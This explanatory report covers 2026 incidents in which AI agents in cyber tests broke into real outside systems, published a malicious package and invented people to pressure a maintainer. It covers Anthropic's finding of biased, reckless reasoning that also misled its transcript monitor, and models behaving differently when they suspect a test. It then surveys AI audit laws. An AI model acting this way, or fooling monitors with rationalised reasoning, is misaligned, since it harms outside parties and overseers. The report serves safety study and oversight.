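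A model withheld from the public still poses a risk of sabotage inside the company that built it. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, but uses it heavily for coding, generating data and other internal work.

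## The cyber tests of 2026 that reached real systems

Several cybersecurity tests in 2026 were an unplanned check on what developers and evaluators had said about AI models. AI agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked outside parties' computer systems. The testers had relied on the test environment to contain the agents, or on the models' training to keep them from harming outsiders. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, but six weeks later it concluded that its models had also misbehaved.

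### What happened

Most of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent tries to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data, the "flag". Testers usually switch off the filters that would block a cyberattack, to find out the most a model can do.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly isolated environment through an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that the campaign lasted more than four days and compromised accounts on four other services, and describes it as an attempt to steal the answers to a benchmark. METR, which investigated independently, thought in August that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored.

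Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents. In each, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but an error in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user records and deleted an account. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system and stopped after recognising a real company's name.

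Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and Anthropic thinks all of them belonged to security firms that inspect new packages. One machine leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The fourth incident, which Anthropic did not find until August, involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

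AISI had left the internet connection on so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models between 25 and 28 July. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented people to pressure a maintainer (a developer who approves changes) into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but thought that several cases had come close to causing it and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

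### What the earlier assurances had covered

In the system card for Mythos 5, published in June, Anthropic called the model's behaviour in alignment tests "roughly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the alignment risk in the card's summary from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. AISI's test began a month later. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment to "low".

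None of the incidents was a catastrophe, so they do not prove that "very low" was wrong. The comparison with Opus 4.8 looks more doubtful, because when Anthropic later recreated the conditions of the incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about twice as often as Opus 4.8.

AISI had been more careful about its own clean results. In one set of tests, it checked whether models would continue sabotage already under way, and Opus 4.7 never actively did. AISI warned that the tests covered only some kinds of misbehaviour and that models were increasingly aware of being tested. Opus 4.7's attack on a real company was a different kind of misbehaviour. The model treated the attack as part of its job, which a test for sabotage would not necessarily detect.

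AISI was less careful about its test environment. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. AISI therefore trusted its environment partly because it trusted the models it was testing.

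The incident with Opus 4.6 happened in January 2026, the month before Anthropic released the model and rated its sabotage risk "very low but not negligible". The model had accidentally put its target out of reach and tried eight times in all to give up, but a fault in the test software kept the exercise going. The model then broke into an outside organisation's system and read one person's private information. Anthropic wrote in February that it had found no sign of dangerous goals. The intrusion does not contradict this, because the model was still trying to finish its exercise, but Anthropic did not know at the time that its files contained a record of a real intrusion.

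Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, had missed this incident. (A transcript is the full record of a run, including the model's reasoning and actions.) Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding the known incidents is a useful check on the search, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20.

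### The account of 30 July and its withdrawal

In its first account, Anthropic wrote that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The evidence was the models' chain of thought, in which they regularly described the internet as simulated. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported this belief when describing the PyPI case, along with Anthropic's statement that its normal guardrails would have blocked the behaviour.

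On 9 September Anthropic withdrew that interpretation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It now found that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence selectively to justify what they were already doing. It also found recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had described milder forms of both in earlier system cards.

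The mistake in July was to rely on an unvalidated measure, the models' written reasoning. That reasoning may or may not reflect what drives a model's actions, and Anthropic had not yet checked whether it did in these cases. The simulation explanation also fitted Opus 4.7 poorly, because its reasoning described the company as real. Opus 4.7 assumed it had permission, but when Anthropic asked who had given it, the model conceded every time that nobody had.

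### The evidence that changed Anthropic's mind

Anthropic examined the PyPI incident most closely. It showed each piece of output that Mythos 5 had received during the run, without any context, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly called the evidence real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. This comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat, because Anthropic asked the copies for a judgment, while the original model did not have to give one and did not do so 27% of the time. But in the other 72% it described the output as part of the simulation, so the copies and the original disagreed on most of the evidence.

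Anthropic also stopped the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had decided to publish the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of answers. The share then dropped to about 15% and was close to zero by the time of publication. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described its answer as a private note that the operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. These answers are hard to interpret because they depended on how the question was worded. For example, the model often answered "What's going on?" differently from "Are you connected to the real internet?"

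A third method does not depend on the model's reports about itself. Anthropic edited the transcript, restarted the model from that point and recorded what it did next. In one test, Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The share of runs in which the model said the internet was real, or at least hedged, rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. This result is difficult to reconcile with the July account.

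When Anthropic added a line stating that the target was a live machine on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. This makes it hard to describe the model as indifferent to real harm. It seems instead to have continued on hardly any evidence that the target was simulated, unless it had near-proof that the target was real.

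A reminder about which systems were within the exercise stopped the model in 90% of restarts when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

The research model had stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic restarted it from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original outcome may have been luck. Still, a model with a small, independent chance of stopping at each step would probably stop eventually, and Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent.

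Restarting has its own weaknesses. Another model has to simulate the internet's replies, and these may be unrealistic. The model also restarts with a long record of its own bad behaviour, which may make further bad behaviour more likely.

Finally, Anthropic looked at activity inside the models. One tool describes this activity in ordinary language, and another measures how closely it resembles the activity that usually precedes a particular word. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of them (19%) the first tool's description indicated that the environment was real. That could mean the model had doubts it did not write down. But the tool can produce unfounded descriptions, and Anthropic considers the results inconclusive on their own.

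The experiments with edited transcripts seem to be the strongest of this evidence, because they compare the same model under different conditions. However, Anthropic says that in practice it puts the most trust in written reasoning and answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience with them. It also relied heavily on AI models' classifications of the results and could not check all of them by hand. It has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

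### Why the audits gave no warning

Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within its permitted scope.

The tests were also too weak to help Anthropic choose between two versions of Mythos 5 that it had trained. Only one had practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where only accepting failure was rewarded. The version without this practice did slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

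Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out this training was a mistake. It has since built a test of biased reasoning, scored from 1 (best) to 10. The released Mythos 5 averages about 4.1, while a version given a broader set of such training averages about 2.8. This comparison differs slightly from the one Anthropic faced before release, but it suggests that a more targeted test could have shown a difference that the general audit could not.

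One of Anthropic's safeguards would also have failed. The company's August risk report had described an AI monitor that reads transcripts after the event and flags sabotage or unusually reckless behaviour. Given the PyPI transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it too accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. When the model's reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that AISI also raised the concern that biased reasoning can make harmful actions look harmless to anyone monitoring them.

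Safety arguments often assume that such layers fail independently. If a model misbehaves in one run in ten and a monitor misses one case in ten, only one run in a hundred should go wrong unnoticed. But if the reasoning that misleads the model also misleads the monitor, the figure could be close to one in ten.

Other safeguards did better. Anthropic's new monitors, which can halt a run in progress, reliably caught the behaviour. The filters on its public models would have blocked all three incidents it had first disclosed. This finding supports its view that ordinary users were unlikely to see anything similar, though it concerns the filters rather than the models' behaviour.

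### Recreating the incidents

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to compare models. In one, another AI system, acting as an auditor, simulates the internet and sets a capture-the-flag exercise that cannot be solved within its stated scope. Severely harmful actions include faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. A second scenario uses ordinary programming tasks that cannot be finished without crossing the boundary of a sandbox (an isolated environment).

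| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The rates in the first column come from 150 runs, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between Mythos 5 and its successors. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did no better in that scenario than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so their improvement is mostly over Mythos 5, which did unusually badly. In the sandbox scenario, the newer models did better than all the earlier ones. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst performer there too, although its own figures show a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6.

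Anthropic warns against taking the percentages literally. The auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, and nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear limits. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%). That exercise was often solvable and AISI counted different things, but the gap between 21% and 82% suggests the warning is justified.

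The greatest difficulty in interpreting these results is that the internet in the tests was simulated. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly said that something about the situation was fake. In about a quarter of the harmful runs, Mythos 5 accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. A model that takes harmful actions only after correctly concluding that nobody can get hurt may pose no danger, but it may be seriously dangerous if it reaches the same conclusion on the real internet, as Mythos 5 did.

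Anthropic's simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack produced a more informative clean result, with none of Anthropic's eight current models attacking the simulated company. Anthropic also tested a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained on tasks that encourage reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. That version attacked in 38% of runs. This positive control shows that the test can detect a model willing to attack, but not whether it would detect one that hid its willingness.

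### Two readings of the same incident

On 23 October Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses of what happened in AISI's test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and AISI's report (2026) both treat Mythos 5's conduct as a failure of alignment as well as security. Both organisations replayed the transcript of the attack on the open-source project.

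Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers inserted explicit proof that the developers were real. AISI also found that telling the model its target was a real person outside the test did not make attacks less frequent.

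The same article reports that a warning about harm to real people, added to the model's notes before the attack began, reduced the rate from 83% to 13%. An early warning may therefore help where a late one does not, which would fit the momentum effect that Anthropic described in September.

Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the rates are low in newer models. According to *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on AI certification, Anthropic doubts that the models' awareness of being tested explains the low rates. AISI found in its own evaluations that newer Anthropic models mention being evaluated far more often, and considers it unclear whether the lower rate reflects this awareness or better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the disagreement in the same way.

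The September results give Anthropic's view some support. In its simulations, models did severe harm only after saying that the situation was fake. Newer models reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5, and were less likely to act harmfully when they did. If they had simply become quicker to suspect that a situation was fake, they should have done more harm.

A model that believes the internet it is using is fake can see an attack as harmless, while one that believes its behaviour is being assessed can see good behaviour as worthwhile, and may not write that belief down. A newer model could therefore mention evaluations more often, as AISI found, and still be less inclined to excuse an attack as part of a simulation. AISI's caution seems right for now. Anthropic has shown that the newer models attack less in replays, but the low rate is evidence about real use only if the models would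 behave the same way when they did not suspect a test.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To settle this, researchers would need to change the model's awareness of being tested and keep everything else the same. OpenAI and Apollo Research's experiment, which suppressed or inserted reasoning about being tested, is a precedent. Comparing runs in which a model mentions being tested with runs in which it does not would be a poor way to answer the question, because the two groups may differ in other ways and a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

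Researchers could replay the open-source attack from the same point with Mythos 5 and a newer model, suppressing the internal activity associated with awareness of being tested in some runs and strengthening it in others. Suppose the newer model attacks in 10% of ordinary replays. If the rate stays near 10% under suppression, awareness is probably not the reason the newer model attacks less often. If it rises to 80%, close to the rate for Mythos 5, awareness explains nearly all of the improvement. A rate of 40% would suggest that awareness explains only part of it.

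The experiment should change the model's belief about whether the target is real separately from its belief about whether anyone is assessing it. If both changed together, their effects could cancel out, and the researchers might conclude that awareness of being tested has no effect. They would also need a control that disturbs the model's internal activity by the same amount in an irrelevant way, since any large disturbance might make the model behave worse.

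Researchers could test the suppression method with a positive control, by training a model to attack except when it recognises a test and then checking whether the method makes it attack. If the method failed, a low attack rate in the newer model would mean little. Even if the method succeeded, it might not work on a model that recognises tests in some other way.

A version that takes less work would change only the text the model sees. Souly (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describes tests that already vary the scenario, such as how much autonomy the model has and whether it faces replacement, and names evaluation awareness as a limitation. Researchers could add or remove signs of a test within this design, but a model might still recognise the test from a sign they had not thought to remove.

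### Outside investigators

AISI cannot always run such experiments before a release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic did not give the institute early access to Mythos 5.1. Brinsa, citing the *Financial Times*, writes that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of a frontier release, and that the company had not explained the decision, which may not have been its alone.

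Anthropic has agreed to let METR independently investigate all four of its incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred and interview employees, who may share confidential information with it. The first agreement, which Anthropic had signed by 9 September, runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic and METR can extend it. AISI said in August that it also intended to have METR review its incident, but it had not settled the scope.

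METR could test Anthropic's revised account by classifying a sample of the transcripts itself, without seeing the grades Anthropic's models gave them. METR will also cover the January incident, which Anthropic has examined much less closely than the other three.

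## Laws and agreements that call for AI certification or audit

METR can investigate Anthropic's incidents only because Anthropic agreed to it. In 2026, Illinois and California passed laws on outside checks of AI companies, and six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on the same subject. The European Union already had a law requiring formal assessment of some AI systems, but it has postponed the requirement, largely because the technical standards were late. The American schemes check whether a company follows its procedures or whether the assessor is fit to do the work, and none of them has an outside assessor certify that a model is safe.

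### Certifying a model, a company or an assessor

To certify a model itself, for example as unable to help a novice make a biological weapon, an assessor needs a test that detects this ability. Certifying a company's process means confirming that the company does certain things, such as testing every model before release and keeping its filters switched on. Auditors can check this from records, interviews and inspections, even if nobody knows how good the company's tests are. Certifying an assessor confirms only that a person or firm has the skills and independence to judge others.

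An auditor could correctly confirm that a company ran every test in its policy, and the model could still be dangerous because the tests would not detect the hazard. Similarly, the Boeing 737 MAX met the FAA's requirements, but two of the planes crashed within five months.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to product certification. Before selling a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. The provider must also declare that the system meets the Act's requirements and attach the CE mark, which is also used on toys and electrical goods.

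Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, providers assess their own systems, with no outside examiner, for most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring, education and credit scoring. They check their own quality management system and technical documentation. A maker of face-recognition software can also do this if it has fully applied the official standards. Otherwise it must hire a notified body, an assessor that a national authority has approved. AI inside a product that other EU laws already regulate, such as a medical device, goes through that product's usual procedure.

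The Act's requirements are too general to test a system against. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn such phrases into specific methods, and a system that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

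When the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, it gave the missing standards as a reason. The delay became law on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

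Postponement was probably better than asking assessors to certify systems against standards that did not exist. But companies can keep selling the systems in the meantime, and unlike a drug company with an accelerated approval, they do not have to run a confirmatory study. The standards may also leave evaluation methods unvalidated. A standard could require a company to measure and record accuracy without requiring it to show that the measurement predicts how the system performs in use, and a company that followed the standard would still get the presumption.

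A different part of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as Claude, and it does not provide for certification. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but no such protocol exists for many of the hazards. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but does not require them.

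### Illinois audits a company's compliance

Illinois is the first US state to require audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York have similar laws on frontier AI, but neither requires an independent audit.

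Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must address areas including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, outside evaluations and the dangers of models used only internally, according to LegiScan's summary in *IL SB0315* (2026). An auditor then judges whether the developer is in "substantial compliance" with the law and assesses its internal controls, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Auditors must have demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts. The developer must post a summary and a redacted version of the audit report.

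This standard will exist when the audits begin, but the company being audited writes much of it. Audits against such a standard are better at catching some failures than others. An auditor who inspected Anthropic's controls early in 2026 might have noticed that its biological filters were not running on the contractor platforms, since anyone with access could have checked that. The same auditor might have found nothing wrong with Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, because Anthropic had carried out the assessment its policy called for. METR objected that the assessment did not support the conclusion.

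People may also mistake a compliance audit for a judgment of the model itself. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) refers to audits "of frontier AI models", while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual audit of developers' compliance. Both are law firm publications for clients. If lawyers can describe these as audits of models, a company advertising a clean audit report probably will too.

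The law also requires developers to let employees report concerns anonymously, give them monthly updates and send quarterly summaries to officers and directors, Davis Wright Tremaine reports. Tips can reveal problems that planned tests miss. For example, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors had an unauthorised key to its models.

### California registers and designates assessors

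California's governor signed two laws about assessors on 9 September 2026. Neither certifies a model, and neither requires a developer to hire anyone.

California's SB 813 lets the state designate qualified assessors, which it calls independent verification organisations. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical staff and is independent of the companies it assesses. Applicants also submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, so assessors will choose their own tests and the state will judge whether they seem competent to do so.

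The legislature scaled back the original bill considerably. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the successive versions, shows that the original would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify models and applications. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. If the certificate was wrong because the test behind it had not been validated, this presumption would have shifted the loss from the developer to the victim.

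A later version kept part of this idea. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the approved bodies could have assessed a model against an "advanced safety standard". The final law defines audits only as checks of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. In a lawsuit, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. The agency must also state prominently on its website that publishing the criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system.

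The companion law, AB 1405, regulates who may sell these compliance audits. From 1 January 2029 auditors must register with the same agency, and the public will be able to report misconduct. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so they can still go ahead if none is available.

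AB 1405 requires each auditor to file a description of the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods. An auditor that makes no such claims does not have to provide this description. Each audit report must also list what the auditor did not examine and any serious gaps in the evidence. A reader could use this information to begin to judge how much to trust a clean result. But auditors may redact trade secrets from their filings, and they only have to give the report to the company that hired them.

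The bill's conflict-of-interest rules weakened as it moved through the legislature. An early version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired soon afterward still has a reason to be lenient. The law does bar auditors from evaluating systems or controls they designed.

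Licensed accountants can satisfy most of the reporting and independence rules by following their own profession's standards. Those standards are much older and better tested than any in AI, but they cover how to gather evidence and stay impartial, not how to judge whether a biology test would detect a dangerous model.

More rules may follow. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that the governor had asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether evaluators should work inside the largest developers and whether the state should define an adequate AI audit.

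### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It followed a summer in which AI agents attacked outside companies during tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

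Each company promises four layers of checks. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team will make sure this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same thing independently. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside assessor will judge whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".

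That is an audit of the company's controls, and "as intended" means as the company intended. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards together.

Administration officials met the companies again on 3 December and set deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and its board committee should have met to review compliance.

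The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before they have to finish the standards. This may be harmless if the auditors spend January preparing. But if the auditors help write the standards, they will later judge their own work, which California's AB 1405 would forbid. The board committees may also have little to review by their deadline at the end of January, since the standards are due the same day.

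The accord had started to reassure people by 30 September, before any auditor had assessed anything under it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that day that it should give people more confidence that each company's technology "will work as intended".

The table compares the five schemes.

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Standard | Does the standard exist? | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
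| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | A system and its provider's quality management | The Act, with harmonised standards for the details | The detailed standards are late | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | A developer's compliance and internal controls | The law and the developer's own framework | Yes, but the developer writes the framework | Yes, from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | An assessor's competence and independence | Criteria from a state agency | Due by January 2028 | No |
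| California AB 1405 | Controls a company needs to comply with state law | Industry standards, where available | Only for some parts of the work | Auditors must register from 2029, but the law does not require audits |
| White House accord | Whether a company's controls work as intended | The company's own minimum standards | Due by 31 January 2027 | No |

### What the UK judged premature

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered how to ensure the quality of AI assessors. It counted over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, worth about £1 billion a year, and said that the quality of their services was unclear. Certificates in AI assurance existed, but none had been issued by an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. The roadmap also cited an estimate that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures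 that could cause harm.

The government considered certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use and accrediting the firms they work for. It put certification of AI products outside the roadmap's scope, so it did not decide whether certifying a model was premature. The AI Security Institute had said in 2024 that the science was too nascent for certifying models.

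The government thought that immediately setting up a regulated industry body and a standard for individual professionals "may be premature", because the market was so new. Nobody had settled which skills an assessor needs or what the profession should cover, and there were few suitable courses. But the government still considered certifying or registering professionals the most promising route for the near term. A consortium would begin with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and certification or registration would follow, perhaps starting with auditors.

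The roadmap said that the market was not yet mature enough to benefit fully from certifying processes or accrediting firms. A process certificate might, for instance, cover how a firm tests a system for bias. But firms often combine such methods differently for each client, so a certificate for one method would give little information about the whole service. Best practice was also still emerging, and certification might imply "consensus where it does not exist". Firms might then hesitate to adopt a better method because their certificates covered the old one.

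Time and cost were further objections. Cybersecurity certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, took six months to a year on average, and many firms decided against it because of the expense. Frontier AI develops faster than that. Anthropic published its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and the system card for Mythos 5 in June.

Accrediting firms was difficult for a different reason, because their services vary so much that general requirements would be hard to write, and accredited firms would have only a few narrow standards to certify against. The roadmap suggested that checking a firm's management system might be the most feasible step for now. UKAS was running a pilot of this kind, in which it accredited organisations to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. This certificate also concerns process,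 since it shows that a company has an orderly system for handling AI.

California's SB 813 resembles the accreditation that Britain postponed. The state has until 2028 to write the criteria, but the British objection will still apply if methods are no more settled by then. Britain's caution also has a drawback, since companies can keep buying assurance of unknown quality while the profession develops. The roadmap's statement that this quality was unclear is more convincing because the roadmap was partly a plan to help the assurance industry grow.

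### Four days to test Astra

Even a skilled assessor needs time and access. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, had an agreement with OpenAI for five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release. NPR reports that SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

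Suppose 20 days of testing would have a 90% chance of finding a particular hazard, and each day has the same chance of finding it if earlier days have not. Four days would then have a 37% chance. If 20% of models have the hazard, a model with a clean result after 20 days has a 2.4% chance of having it, compared with 13.6% after four days. Real testing is less even, and SecureBio may have spent its four days on the most important questions, but a narrower assessment provides no evidence about the subjects it leaves out.

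SecureBio at least disclosed the shortfall, because AEF-1 asks evaluators to describe their working conditions and conflicts of interest. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this. The Illinois audits will not solve this problem, because they check compliance once a year and do not test each new model.

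Governments can also be excluded, as the UK's AI Security Institute reportedly was before the release of Mythos 5.1. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order created a government review of frontier models before their release, but PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes the review as voluntary too.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors mainly need access to people. He said an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team.

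An auditor's presence may change how a model behaves. Krywko describes an August experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who they were told they were talking to. The models tended to answer more cautiously when told that the person worked for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. If models also recognise outside auditors, a test could find fewer problems than occur in ordinary use, with no sign of why.

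### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with a right to publish and access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. This would solve much of the problem of time, because the evaluators would not have to wait for a release. It could also make it harder for them to stay independent. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo thought that auditors would make friends with the staff they were supposed to criticise.

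Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings merely because they were unfavourable. Outsiders would have trouble telling which kind of material had been removed. Evaluators can partly guard against this by stating whether the company removed anything, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. According to NPR, the companies' press releases did not mention this possible conflict of interest, and Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment. The relationship does not mean that Accenture will be lenient, but an unfavourable report could hurt sales of products that Accenture helps to promote. Readers of a favourable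 report could not tell whether this had influenced it.

Refusing payment from AI companies only partly removes an evaluator's conflict of interest. METR accepts no payment from them, but it has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with them because they give it access to unreleased models and free computing power. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had admitted to being careful because they wanted companies to let them back in.

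Government evaluators can also have conflicts of interest. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the US Commerce Department's AI safety centre were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

OpenAI took a different approach in November, when it announced agreements with four evaluators. They may get access to unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the staff responsible. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

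- Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards).
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it discovers.

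Of these arrangements, Transluce's task comes closest to checking whether the tests themselves work. Apollo's second question is similar, since it concerns what a safeguard would miss. Using four evaluators also reduces the chance that one firm's blind spot or business interests will determine the result, but OpenAI chose all four and decided what each would examine. It described the agreements as a first phase, with the reports still to come.

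### The dispute over licensed private verifiers

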